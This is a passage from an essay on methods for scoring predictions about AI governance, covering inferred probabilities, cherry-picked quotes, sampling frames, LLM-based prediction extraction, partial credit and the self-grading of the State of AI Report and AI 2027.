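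The good calibration may be partly due to the readers who inferred the probabilities. In the 2010 paper, Lehner and colleagues report that only 4 of 147 inferred probabilities were 100%, whereas intelligence analysts who stated their own numbers in another study gave 100% for more than a quarter of their forecasts. The documents may have left out the certainties. But readers also tend to moderate what they read. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found this in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, when people guessed what words such as "very likely" were intended to mean in a climate report. If readers infer 85% where an overconfident author meant 98%, she will look better calibrated than she was.

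Hindsight may also have inflated the scores. For 11 of the 14 documents, readers inferred probabilities years after the events, and a reader who knows that something happened may unconsciously decide that the author expected it. To check, Lehner and colleagues had readers infer probabilities for three Stratfor forecasts at the start of the period they covered. If hindsight had helped the older documents, they should have scored better than these three, but they scored slightly worse. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the comparison used different documents. Of the 52 events in the three new forecasts, 14 came from a single forecast about Sudan. Readers thought its author considered all 14 very unlikely, and none happened. That one document could account for much of the new forecasts' good score.

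### Intelligence reports against a prediction market

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, used inferred probabilities to compare written reports with a prediction market. The market was open only to people in the American intelligence agencies. Participants used points instead of money to trade shares in possible events, and the price of a share served as the event's probability. Stastny and Lehner drew 99 questions from 41 intelligence reports and posted them on the market. Five experienced analysts who did not take part in the market read the reports and inferred the implied probabilities.

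The market's mean absolute error was 0.302, compared with 0.416 for the reports. Traders had more recent information than the reports contained, but this seems to explain little of the gap. When readers took later events into account in estimating the probabilities a report implied, the reports' error fell only to 0.394.

Readers often disagreed widely about what a report implied. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two readers answered, their inferred probabilities were 0.5 or more apart. Stastny and Lehner write that such a wide spread is evidence that a report made no meaningful forecast, but averaging the readers' probabilities still produces a number that gets scored.

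The reports also looked badly calibrated this time. Of 24 events with inferred probabilities around 70%, only 8 happened. Stastny and Lehner found no obvious explanation, though they suspected that the questions were unusually hard. The way they wrote most of the questions may also have contributed. In their invented example, a report warns that a country will be "more at risk of widespread internal violence", and the question is whether two groups will have a confrontation that kills at least 100 people within a week, which the report's writers never considered. A reader who applies the general warning to such a narrow question will probably infer too high a probability.

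### Mandel's reply

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, reanalysed the data and argued that the inferred probabilities largely reflected the readers' own views. Before opening each report, the readers had written down their own forecast for every question. They then read the report and inferred its forecast on the same scale from 0 to 100. Mandel thought it implausible that people could put aside a number they had just produced, especially when they had to infer the report's forecast from a long, vague text.

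The readers' own forecasts correlated with their inferred ones at 0.52, which is large by the usual standards of psychology. Mandel also compared Brier scores. The market scored 0.188 and the readers' own first forecasts scored 0.194, a statistically indistinguishable result, although each reader had worked alone. The inferred forecasts scored 0.252. Either the experts who wrote the reports were worse forecasters than five less specialised colleagues, or inferring the probabilities added errors. Mandel favours the second explanation, but the data can't show which is right because no report author stated a number.

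The choice of reader also made a large difference. The best of the five readers had an average Brier score of 0.145, and the worst had 0.362. They had read different sets of reports, which may account for part of the gap, but Mandel is still right that the reports would have looked much better or worse if Stastny and Lehner had relied on only one reader.

In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) answered that some correlation between readers' own opinions and the probabilities they infer is inevitable. Suppose someone forecasts next year's monthly temperatures in Toronto and then copies the forecasts from a weather website. The two sets of numbers will agree closely because everyone knows that July is warmer than January, even though the copying is unbiased. To separate bias from common knowledge, Lehner and Stastny compared each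 reader's inferred probabilities with other readers' opinions. That correlation averaged 0.26, against 0.43 with the reader's own opinions. The difference between the squares of these correlations suggests that bias explains about 12% of the variation in inferred probabilities.

This is a good answer to the raw figure of 0.52, but it may understate the bias. Lehner and Stastny assume that one reader's opinions cannot bias another reader's inferences. If the readers share an outlook, though, their opinions will push the inferred numbers in the same direction and also raise the correlation between readers. Five people who all thought governments were ignoring AI could badly misread an optimist's essay, and this test would detect little of the error.

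They also argued that a report may have no correct probability to recover, since an author who wrote "fair chance" may have meant nothing more exact. They had measured how accurate the reports were as readers understood them. That measure makes sense for an intelligence agency that wants to know how well its reports inform policymakers. It is a weaker basis for judging an author, who can reasonably object to a bad score caused by other people's misreadings.

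### Reading an opponent

Mandel found that personal opinion had this much influence on professional analysts, even though they had no obvious stake in whether the reports looked good. People who score predictions about AI governance have often argued publicly for one side, which gives them a stake in the scores.

Barnett's "by far the most likely scenario" shows how much the inferred probability can affect the score. A critic could honestly read the phrase as 90%, and a friend could honestly read it as 45%. If broad safety regulation doesn't arrive, the critic will give him a penalty of 0.81 and the friend will give him 0.20.

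Partisanship and hindsight can also bias inferred probabilities in opposite directions. Hindsight may make the author look more accurate than they were, whereas a hostile reader tends to remember an opponent as having been sure of whatever turned out wrong. The two errors may not cancel, and Mandel's data do not show which would be larger in a dispute about AI policy.

### A small worked example

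Suppose a commentator wrote this in January 2025: "Congress is unlikely to pass a law on frontier AI any time soon. The states will probably fill the gap. Voluntary promises may well be the main check on the biggest developers, though a serious accident would change everything."

The scorer leaves out the remark about an accident because it is conditional. She assigns the other claims a period from January 2025 to November 2026, since "any time soon" gives no end date. Three readers then infer probabilities, and two raters who have not seen the paragraph judge the outcomes. All the readers' and raters' answers are invented for this example.

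| Statement | Readers | Average | Raters | Brier penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Congress will pass a law on frontier AI | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.15 | false; false | 0.02 |
| The states will fill the gap | 0.75, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.75 | true; too vague | 0.06 |
| Voluntary promises will be the main check on the biggest developers | 0.80, 0.30, 0.55 | 0.55 | true; false | not scored |

The commentator's average penalty is an excellent 0.04, but it covers only two claims, and one of those depends on a single rater's idea of what filling a gap means. The claim about voluntary promises, the most interesting of the three, is left out because one rater was thinking of federal law and the other of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. If a third rater broke the tie, its penalty would be 0.20 or 0.30, and the commentator's average would rise to 0.10 or 0.13.

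Averaging the readers' numbers before scoring also helps authors whose readers disagree. If the claim about voluntary promises counts as true, the average of 0.55 receives a penalty of 0.20. Scoring the readers separately gives penalties of 0.04, 0.49 and 0.20, which average 0.24. This is true in general:

average of the separate penalties = penalty of the average + variance of the readers' numbers

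When readers infer different probabilities from a forecast, its author gets a better score if the scorer averages those probabilities before scoring than if the scorer scores each one and averages the results. Stastny and Lehner calculated their results both ways and reached the same conclusion about the market, but a scorer judging individual authors should publish both figures.

Replacing the reader who answered 0.30 with a hostile one who takes "may well" to mean 0.90 raises the average from 0.55 to 0.75. If the claim counts as false, the penalty rises from 0.30 to 0.56, although the text and the other two readers are unchanged.

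### Safeguards

A scorer can meet Mandel's objection to the order of the questions by asking readers to infer the author's probability before asking for their own. The scorer should still collect the readers' own probabilities, because Mandel could not have found the problem without them. With those answers, the scorer can check whether readers who expected strict regulation also inferred that the author expected it.

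Mandel also pointed out that nobody had tested whether a reader would infer the same probability from the same passage twice. A scorer can test this by giving readers some of the passages again a few weeks later. If their answers change a lot, the inferred probabilities are too unreliable to use in judging the author.

The choice of readers matters more in AI governance than it did in the intelligence studies. Lehner and colleagues recommend including some people who know little about the subject, since they are less likely to know what happened. For essays about AI, the scorer should also remove the author's name and recruit both optimists and pessimists as readers. If the optimists infer 80% from a passage and the pessimists infer 40%, the scorer should publish both numbers and describe the passage as too vague to score. Ideally, the scorer should collect these inferences when the essay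 comes out, before anyone knows the outcome.

Mandel wanted evidence that raters agree with one another about whether events happened, which Stastny and Lehner had not collected. At least two raters should therefore judge every event, and the scorer should report how often they agreed and how many events they could not settle. Listing rival authors' statements together in neutral wording would make it harder for raters to guess whose prediction they are judging.

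When a passage uses a common probability word, the scorer can avoid inference. Mandel suggested translating such words into numbers that readers or analysts supply separately. For example, a scorer could replace every "likely" with 75%, the median answer in Kucharski's quiz. This ignores context, but it treats both camps alike. It doesn't work for a phrase like "we see limited progress", which contains no probability word.

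Even with these precautions, the method suits collections of forecasts better than single ones. In the 2010 paper, Lehner and colleagues recommend an ordinary critical review for judging one forecast or document, and reserve accuracy scores for comparing larger groups of forecasts. Mandel prefers a test that avoids inference by asking everyone the same well-defined questions in advance, much like the tournaments that Tetlock and colleagues propose.

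## Cherry-picked quotes and the choice of what to score

Even a clear prediction can give a false picture of its author's track record if someone chose it after seeing the outcome. An author could publish 40 forecasts, each with a defined event, probability, date and source, and a critic could grade five of them correctly but still mislead readers by picking five that failed.

People choose which of an author's statements to quote and which author represents a whole camp, and they cut qualifiers from the sentences they quote.

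### Picking the quotes

Suppose a commentator has made 40 checkable statements about AI policy, of which 32 came true and 8 did not. A critic who wants to quote five misses has eight to choose from. If the critic instead drew five statements at random, the chance of getting nothing but misses would be

C(8, 5) / C(40, 5) = 56 / 658,008 ≈ 0.000085

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. That is less than once in 10,000 draws. A typical random draw of five would contain one miss.

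If the commentator had given every statement an 80% chance, she would be perfectly calibrated, since 32 of the 40 came true. The critic's five quotes would still make her look unreliable. An admirer could instead quote five of her hits, and readers would find that selection harder to spot, because five statements drawn at random would all be hits 31% of the time.

Hand-picked misses can still count against a forecaster who claimed to be nearly certain. Suppose she gave all 40 statements a 99% chance. If those probabilities were accurate and the statements were independent, the chance of five or more misses would be about 1 in 20,000. But the critic has to know roughly how many statements she made, because five misses would be unremarkable among 500 statements at 99%.

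Futurists often benefit because nobody knows how many predictions they have made. The blogger Dan Luu, who graded the predictions of well-known futurists, points out that someone with 20 correct predictions out of 500 is right 4% of the time but can still advertise 20 successes. Hardly anyone will check the other 480. Gizmodo, in an article on Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions about 2014, observes that people remember the hits of futurists they like and forget the misses.

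### Picking the speaker

A camp with no forecasting skill will often include someone with a perfect record. If 50 optimists about AI governance each make six predictions, and every prediction is an independent coin flip, there is a 54% chance that at least one of them gets all six right. There is also a 54% chance that at least one gets all six wrong. The optimists may therefore be able to quote a member who was always right, and their opponents may be able to quote an optimist who was always wrong.

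Barnett runs into this difficulty. He thinks stories about AI catastrophe usually assume that humanity is inattentive, and he cites Hobbhahn's scenario as an example, but one scenario can't show that they usually do.

Luu tried to choose his speakers fairly by taking them from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Every one he graded had a poor record. He wanted some accurate forecasters for contrast, so he added people he remembered as having been right, including Bill Gates and the economist Bryan Caplan, and he admits that this could introduce bias. Part of the gap between the two groups must come from how he chose them. He can better defend adding the programmer Steve Yegge, who kept making accurate predictions after Luu first noticed him, though only those later predictions are a fair test.

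Luu also drew criticism for judging a group by one example. He distrusted a set of grades because many of the graders read LessWrong, and he supported his low opinion of such forums with a popular comment he considered obviously wrong. Readers discussing *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply posted on LessWrong, found the comment, which was about why so few cars have six doors and had five upvotes. They objected that one such comment was weak evidence about the forum, and some thought the comment might be right.

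### Cutting the qualifier

A quotation can be accurate word for word and still misrepresent the prediction. For example, a critic could quote Barnett's prediction of "reasonable-looking regulations", leave out his concession that regulations sometimes fail, and make it seem that he promised regulation would work.

Leaving the probability out of a quoted forecast can increase its penalty. If the United States adopts no rules on deception before 2035, Barnett's 60–90% forecast gets a penalty of 0.56, calculated from the midpoint of his range. If a critic reports only that he said the rules "will" come, the penalty can rise to 1.

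Missing context can also make an author look more accurate than they were. Luu discusses the belief that the inventor Buckminster Fuller predicted Bitcoin. In the interview that people cite, Fuller predicted an accounting system that would measure wealth in energy, and he argued that because nobody can destroy energy, wealth could only increase. Bitcoin uses a lot of energy, but it has almost none of the other properties Fuller described.

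The novelist Robert Heinlein wrote in 1949, "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." The sentence comes from a passage about old people retiring to the Moon, which suggests that he meant travel for ordinary people. Quoted alone, it looks like a correct prediction, because Sputnik flew eight years later. A scorer should therefore store the surrounding paragraph with every quotation and grade them together.

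### The argument over Yudkowsky's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, has said that misaligned AI is almost certain to kill everyone. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) urged readers to be wary of deferring to that estimate. He called Yudkowsky's record on technology at best fairly mixed and gave several examples of wrong or overconfident predictions, including that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction and that Yudkowsky's team could build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability) before 2010.

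Yudkowsky's defenders can object that a list of misses, even if accurately quoted, doesn't show how often his predictions were right. Both of these predictions also date from around 2000, when he was about 20, so they may reveal little about his later judgement. One critic in the discussion accepted that Yudkowsky was systematically overconfident, but argued that readers should correct for this and still give his view of the world considerable weight.

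Garfinkel acknowledged at the start of the post that there were obvious reasons to take Yudkowsky's estimates seriously. After the discussion, he wrote that in a second version he would either drop or more explicitly defend his overall claim about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky. He stood by some of his other views.

Garfinkel's examples are better evidence of overconfidence than of a poor record overall. A few confident misses are enough to make readers doubt someone who claims near-certainty, unless that person made hundreds of confident predictions. To call the whole record mixed, Garfinkel would have needed to count the correct predictions too. Quoting more examples could not settle whether the record was mixed, because each side could keep finding ones that suited it.

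### Fixing the frame first

Scorers can avoid cherry-picking by defining a *sampling frame*, the body of text from which they will draw predictions, before looking at how those predictions turned out. They then grade every prediction in the frame, or a random sample of them.

Arb Research, a consultancy, did this in 2022 for the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, commissioned the work. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and sceptics had replied that past thinkers were bad at predicting so far ahead. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he explains that he wanted people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for having been right. He remembered hearing about the "Big Three" of science fiction, searched for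 the phrase and took the names that came up.

Arb gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three authors' nonfiction. Its researchers searched the files with software and by eye, collected every prediction they could find and dropped those unrelated to technology. They and their contractors then graded each one as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". The table below covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Its last column adds a stricter calculation that counts every ambiguous case as wrong.

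| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right, counting them as wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky concluded that Asimov's record was impressive, Heinlein's was bad and Clarke's was in between. He also reported results for smaller groups of predictions, which readers can easily cherry-pick even after the grading is done. Of Asimov's difficult predictions about technology with a definite date, 5 of 6 (83%) were right, and an admirer could quote that figure and omit the 44%. Karnofsky published both figures and the full list of predictions, and Arb offered readers $5 for every cell of its spreadsheet that they persuaded it to change.

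Arb used only the texts it could get in digital form, so the sample may contain too many hits if people are quicker to digitise an author's most admired essays. Karnofsky also had a stake in the result, because he wanted to show that long-range forecasts deserve attention. But he chose the authors before he knew their scores, although he had glanced at a couple of articles listing some of their good and bad predictions.

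### Luu's objections

Luu thought the grading was too generous. He first objected that Karnofsky's percentages leave out near misses. Luu would leave out only the ambiguous cases, because "a near miss is still a miss". Arb put near misses and ambiguous cases in the same category, so nobody can calculate the exact effect from the table, but Luu's percentages would fall between its last two columns.

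Luu also objected that Arb had marked some statements "unambiguously right" that he would not have counted as predictions. One was that the computer's ability to foster human creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". Another was a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. Others were only claims that an existing trend, such as the harm from pollution, would become more apparent. Luu argued that statements like these could hardly have turned out false. He added that hit rates for vague predictions can't be compared with those for precise ones.

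*Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* defends near misses, although it refers to a different set of grades, which LessWrong readers gave to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Someone who in 1960 predicts an unlikely event for 2010 is technically wrong if it happens in 2011, but that is a very different error from predicting an event for 1965 that still hasn't happened. Gavin Leech, one of Arb's researchers, offers another partial defence of generous reading. He often smirked at an old claim, then realised that it had come true under a different name.

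Luu is right about "may well", because a grader who marks such a statement right when the event happens should be willing to mark it wrong when the event doesn't, and few graders would. But leaving these statements out can make a forecaster look more certain than they were. One commenter on LessWrong noticed that Luu criticises futurists for being too certain but refuses to grade the statements in which they expressed doubt. On reflection, the commenter decided that "may" statements were less useful for judging a record. Still, scorers should either report how many of these statements they dropped or give them inferred probabilities and score them separately.

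Strict and lenient grading can produce very different scores. Kurzweil claims that 86% of his predictions were right, and one article repeating the figure cited a list on Wikipedia. Luu graded that list and found that 4 of the 59 predictions he could rate (7%) were correct. A sampling frame stops people from choosing convenient quotes, but they can still disagree about what counts as a prediction or a success, so the scorer also has to write down those rules before grading.

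### Finding predictions with language models

Scoring whole bodies of work takes a lot of time. Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting the texts. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tested whether language models could do the remaining work of finding and grading the predictions. He tested them on a newspaper article by Asimov that Arb had already covered.

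The first model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same article on different runs, even with settings meant to make its output repeatable. A later model, o1, found between 12 and 17. The number of predictions is the denominator of any hit rate, so these differences change an author's score. If an author made four correct predictions and the model found all four every time, the hit rate would be 67% on a run that found 6 predictions and 24% on a run that found 17.

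On a run that Spicer considered typical, the model's list matched 10 of Arb's 14 predictions. Two of the other four were about fertility, and Spicer suspects that the model excluded them as unrelated to technology. The remaining two were about space, and the model had probably merged them with similar claims. The model gave seven of the 10 matched predictions the same grade as Arb did. Spicer had adjusted his instructions a few times to bring the grades closer to Arb's, so agreement might be lower on a new text. Both models are now old, and newer ones may produce more consistent lists, which a scorer can easily check by running the search several times and comparing the results.

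Later projects are much larger. dschnurr (2025) built a system that extracts and grades every prediction on All-In, a podcast about technology and politics. By its grades, most of the hosts did little better than a coin flip overall, and David Sacks, who became President Trump's adviser on AI, did best on AI topics. Sacks's ranking needs some caution, because when a scorer divides a few hosts' predictions into many topics, someone has to come first in each.

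Karpathy (2025), in *HN Time Capsule*, chose what to score by date. He took all 930 articles that reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum for programmers, in December 2015, and had ChatGPT 5.1 grade how well the commenters had foreseen the next ten years, for about $60. Using a whole month prevents anyone from picking only famous threads. But the project's website also ranks commenters in a hall of fame, and with so many commenters, some of those at the top were probably lucky.

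A fixed frame helps less when the forecast itself was an unusual choice. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* applies Arb's grades, from 0 for wrong to 2 for right, to a scenario that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario averaged 1.43, against 0.82 for Asimov's predictions. Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average, so the comparison favors Kokotajlo, as the evaluation acknowledges. The score of one well-known scenario also doesn't show how the forgotten scenarios of 2021 would have scored.

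*Decoding Market Emotions in Cryptocurrency Tweets via Predictive Statement Classification* (2026) measured how well models recognise predictions in a set of 3,116 tweets, 1,116 of which contained predictions. GPT-4o's labels agreed with human labels with a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If GPT-4o and the humans each marked about 36% of the tweets as predictions, they agreed on roughly 88% of all the tweets. The rules required annotators to ignore unclear predictions and keep only the dominant one in each tweet. In AI governance, those rules would exclude much of what a scorer wants to study.

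Anyone checking such a system has to look for the predictions it missed as well as the mistakes it made. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) used a language model to find news sentences that cite prediction market odds. Two people who had not seen the model's labels checked 303 items. The first checker judged that about 99% of the sentences the model had flagged did cite odds. This figure measures precision, the share of flagged sentences that are correct. It doesn't measure recall, the share of all sentences citing odds that the model found, because the checkers looked only at flagged sentences. The researchers tested recall separately on a small hand-built set.

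Recall is more important for preventing cherry-picking. If a system misses mostly dull predictions that came true, or mostly hedged ones, the list will be biased even if every item on it is real. Keyword searches have the same weakness. When Clearer Thinking analysed Elon Musk's predictions, it searched his posts for words such as "predict" and "forecast". A search for those words would miss the State of AI Report's prediction "We see limited progress on global AI governance".

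### A fair frame for AI governance

None of these projects set out to score predictions about AI governance. Someone who wanted to compare optimists and pessimists on that subject could write down a frame like this one before collecting anything:

- **People:** everyone who testified about AI to a committee of the US Congress in 2023, and everyone who published at least two long essays on AI policy that year on a fixed list of websites. Assistants who don't know the outcomes sort them into camps.
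- **Texts:** all their testimony, op-eds, essays and public posts from 2023, including any that archives hold but the author has deleted.
- **Eligible statements:** any claim about what a government, company or international body will do about AI, with a written rule for "may" and "could".
- **Context:** the whole paragraph, and any probability or condition elsewhere in the text that applies to the claim.
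- **Draw:** a random sample, with a limit on how many statements can come from one person.
- **Publication:** the full list of statements, including those the scorer excluded and the reasons.

The essays matter because a sampling frame limited to testimony and newspapers would leave out Barnett. A random sample of 100 statements from each camp is enough to reveal a large difference between camps, though not a small one. If a camp's true hit rate is 80%, the sample's hit rate will usually be within about eight percentage points of that.

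The scorer should also report results separately for each type of text, because people write op-eds, testimony and tweets for different purposes. An op-ed is meant to persuade, so its author may state a prediction more firmly than she believes it. An editor may also cut her qualifications to save space. Somebody else usually writes the headline, so a grader should never treat it as her forecast.

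Written testimony is better evidence of a witness's considered view than answers given aloud. Witnesses prepare it carefully and know that hostile experts may read it, whereas a senator may demand a yes or no during the hearing. But many witnesses speak for an employer. A company's representative who tells senators that voluntary commitments will be enough may be giving the company's position rather than her own forecast.

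People post tweets without an editor and often without their employer's approval, so tweets can reveal what they really thought that day. But tweets also include jokes, exaggerations and passing moods, and leave little room for conditions. People can delete the ones that later look bad, so it helps to save copies early. If a scorer took the optimists' predictions from testimony and the pessimists' from tweets, the pessimists could look reckless just because of the choice of source.

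## Partial credit, self-grading and the counting of claims

Two scorers can publish very different totals for the same predictions because they have to decide who does the grading, how much credit to give a near miss, whether a sentence with two claims counts once or twice, and whether to weight all claims equally. If they make these choices after seeing the outcomes, they can change the total a great deal without getting any facts wrong.

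### Tetlock's test of "almost right"

The largest test of partial credit comes from Philip Tetlock's study of expert forecasters, reported in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) puts the number of predictions they made at about 28,000. Some accounts give 82,361, apparently because they count the three probabilities for each question separately. Collins explains that experts rated three possible outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. For example, a government might lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election.

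Tetlock found that the average expert forecast slightly better than giving every outcome the same chance, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. The best guide to accuracy was how experts thought. "Foxes", who drew on many smaller ideas, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea. Hedgehogs were more likely to call something certain or impossible, and they were often wrong when they did.

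Many experts protested that their failed forecasts had almost come true, but Collins notes that hardly any made the same allowance for rivals. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the book's first chapter, Tetlock describes similar excuses from supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. When nobody found weapons of mass destruction, some asked for more time, while others said that overestimating Saddam Hussein had been the right mistake to make.

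Tetlock tested whether credit for near misses would make up for the hedgehogs' poor scores. He used "fuzzy-set" adjustments, named after a branch of mathematics in which something can belong partly to a category. In the Brier score, (f − o)², an event that nearly happened gets an outcome o between 0 and 1.

An invented example shows how much credit a bold forecaster may need. Suppose that six of ten predicted events happen. A hedgehog gave each event 90%, and a fox gave each 70%. Without any partial credit, their scores are

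hedgehog: 0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.33

fox: 0.6 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.25

A lower score is better, so the fox wins. If the same rule applies to both, the hedgehog ties only if the scorer counts all four failures as half true (0.5). If only two of the four were near misses, the scorer would have to count both as fully true (1). But if only the hedgehog gets credit, it needs a value of only about 0.12 for each failure to tie. Experts who excuse their own near misses but not their rivals' can therefore reverse a ranking with a small adjustment.

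Tetlock's real data gave a similar result. LeCompte's review of Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* reports that near-miss credit helped the hedgehogs, who had more misses to excuse, but that only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap. Tetlock also tried giving extra credit for bold forecasts that came true and making allowances for difficult questions, but neither change let the hedgehogs catch up.

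Scorers of AI predictions can run the same check by calculating each camp's total at several levels of partial credit. If the same camp leads at every reasonable level, the scorers don't need to settle how much credit a near miss deserves.

### The State of AI Report's partials

The State of AI Report (2026) audits its own record and counts 69 graded forecasts from the 2018 to 2025 editions, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. It awards a partial when a forecast got the direction right but failed a specific condition, for instance because a different company drove the predicted trend. Its success rate is 48% if partials count as zero and 57% if they count as half a hit.

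The audit's breakdown by topic leaves out the 2025 edition, so it covers only six forecasts on policy and four on geopolitics. The table below adds the 2025 edition's forecasts and a column that gives full credit to partially correct forecasts.

| Forecasts | Hits, partials, misses | Partials earn 0 | Partials earn ½ | Partials earn 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 69 | 33, 13, 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |
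| 2024 edition (10) | 5, 2, 3 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 2025 edition (10) | 2, 5, 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| Policy (7) | 3, 3, 1 | 43% | 64% | 86% |
| Geopolitics (7) | 2, 2, 3 | 29% | 43% | 57% |

The 2025 forecasts did worse than the 2024 ones only if partly correct forecasts get less than full credit. The hit rate fell from 50% to 20% if they count as misses, but did not change if they count as hits, because both editions had three outright misses.

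Five of the 14 forecasts on policy and geopolitics received partial credit, compared with 8 of the other 55. The difference could be chance, but governments often do part of what a forecaster expected, or do it in a different legal form. The 2025 edition predicted that President Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump issued an order that targeted state laws through lawsuits and pressure over funding, but the authors found no such Supreme Court ruling.

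The authors also gave partials to forecasts that were not near misses. They predicted that opposition to data centres would sway some of the 2026 elections, and graded this a partial before the November elections took place, when "unresolved" would have been a better grade. They gave another partial to a forecast about an investigation during the 2024 American election campaign, explaining that it had not happened yet but there was still time, although they graded other forecasts that had not come true "yet" as misses.

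The State of AI Report also grades some of its hits generously. In 2021 it predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the best existing model's score of 90.88% on a standard test, using a tenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The report cites a model that scored 89.53% with about a fifth as many. That model met neither condition, but the report graded the prediction a hit. Lowering the grade to a partial would reduce the strict rate only from 48% to 46%.

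The authors were sometimes strict too. In 2022 they predicted that an elected politician in Britain, the United States or the European Union would back regulating AI labs the way biosafety labs are regulated. Calls for regulation grew, but the authors found no politician who backed that approach and graded the forecast a miss. A lenient grader could have given it half a point for getting the direction right.

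With only seven forecasts in each group, moving one grade from partial to hit raises the group's half-credit score by seven percentage points. Which group a forecast belongs to is also a matter of choice. "Safety" includes a failed 2019 forecast that a major AI company would substantially change its governance, and a partly successful forecast of an emergency debate at NATO or the UN. "Hardware" includes a failed 2018 forecast about the trade war between America and China. "Geopolitics" includes a forecast that a Chinese lab would make a research breakthrough, which was a hit, and one about investment in defence startups, which was a miss.

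Someone studying governance could reasonably add those safety and hardware forecasts and drop the two about research and startups. The set would then have 15 forecasts instead of 14, with 4 hits, 6 partials and 5 misses. The strict rate would fall from 36% to 27%, and the half-credit rate from 54% to 47%.

### Is a coin flip the right comparison?

The authors defend their 48% record against comparison with a coin flip by saying that most of their forecasts name unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. They argue that someone who predicted that nothing unusual would happen would score well, but readers would learn nothing.

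Anyone who picked specific events at random from everything that could happen in AI next year would almost never be right. Tetlock's chimp, which represents random guessing, had a much easier task because someone had already narrowed each question to three plausible answers. On Econlib (2007), Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock's questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". Tetlock had deliberately left out what he called dumb questions, which experts would have found easy. Collins notes that a question about economic growth did not let the chimp waste any probability on growth of a million per cent. The way a scorer writes the options can therefore make the same expert look better or worse than chance.

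But the State of AI Report doesn't offer a better comparison, such as an estimate of how often events like the ones it predicts usually happen. A sceptic who had bet against all 69 forecasts would have won 36 on the strict count, or 52%, slightly better than the report did.

They also made some forecasts that little would change. They expected that no self-driving company would pass 15 million miles in 2019, that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, that Nvidia's rivals would not significantly weaken its position, and that global AI governance would make limited progress. They graded all four as hits. Without these four forecasts, the strict rate is 45%.

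The authors could provide a fairer benchmark by asking outside forecasters to give a probability for each prediction on the day it is published. An average probability of 30% across the 69 forecasts would have implied about 21 hits, which would make the authors' 33 impressive. An average of 50% would have implied 34 or 35, which would make their record ordinary.

### AI 2027 and the weight of each item

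AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes how AI might develop through 2027 and includes many figures tied to specific dates. One of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, also wrote the 2021 scenario that scored well in Arb's grading. Because AI 2027 describes a process, its authors graded it mainly by speed. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares real progress with the predicted pace, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast.

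The authors report that progress ran at 58–66% of the predicted pace, depending on how they combined the results, and they use 65% as a round figure. They calculated a figure for each category of prediction, then combined the categories. When they weighted every prediction equally instead, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule.

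Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the seven predictions about computing power averaged 95% of the expected pace, and the other eight averaged 57.5%. The mean of all 15 is

(7 × 95% + 8 × 57.5%) / 15 = 75%

Now suppose that the other eight belong to four categories, each with an average of 57.5%. Computing power becomes one category out of five, and the mean is

(95% + 4 × 57.5%) / 5 = 65%

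The authors defend the lower figure by saying that they are mostly unsure how capable a given amount of computing power will make AI, and that they can track capabilities directly. This reason is sensible, and they published both results. The choice also made their scenario look less accurate, which counts in their favour. But their own expectations had shifted to later dates during 2025, so the lower figure fits what they now believe. If they had fixed the weights when they published the scenario, readers would have less reason to wonder whether those beliefs influenced the choice.

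Whether a prediction was a near miss can depend on where the grader starts measuring. The scenario expected AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, which is 88% of the predicted level if the grader measures from zero, but only 19% of the predicted gain (2.5 points out of 13) if the grader measures from 72%. The second calculation is fairer, because AI had already reached 72% before the forecast began.

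An error in a graph also gave the authors two possible scores for their forecast of AI's "time horizon", which is the length of the coding tasks, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with a given success rate. Progress ran at 66% of the pace of the incorrect curve they had originally published, but at 104% of the pace of a central prediction of their actual model. They disclosed both numbers. A scorer judging the published forecast should use 66%, because readers saw that curve, and can mention the corrected figure as evidence about the model.

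### "Seems correct"

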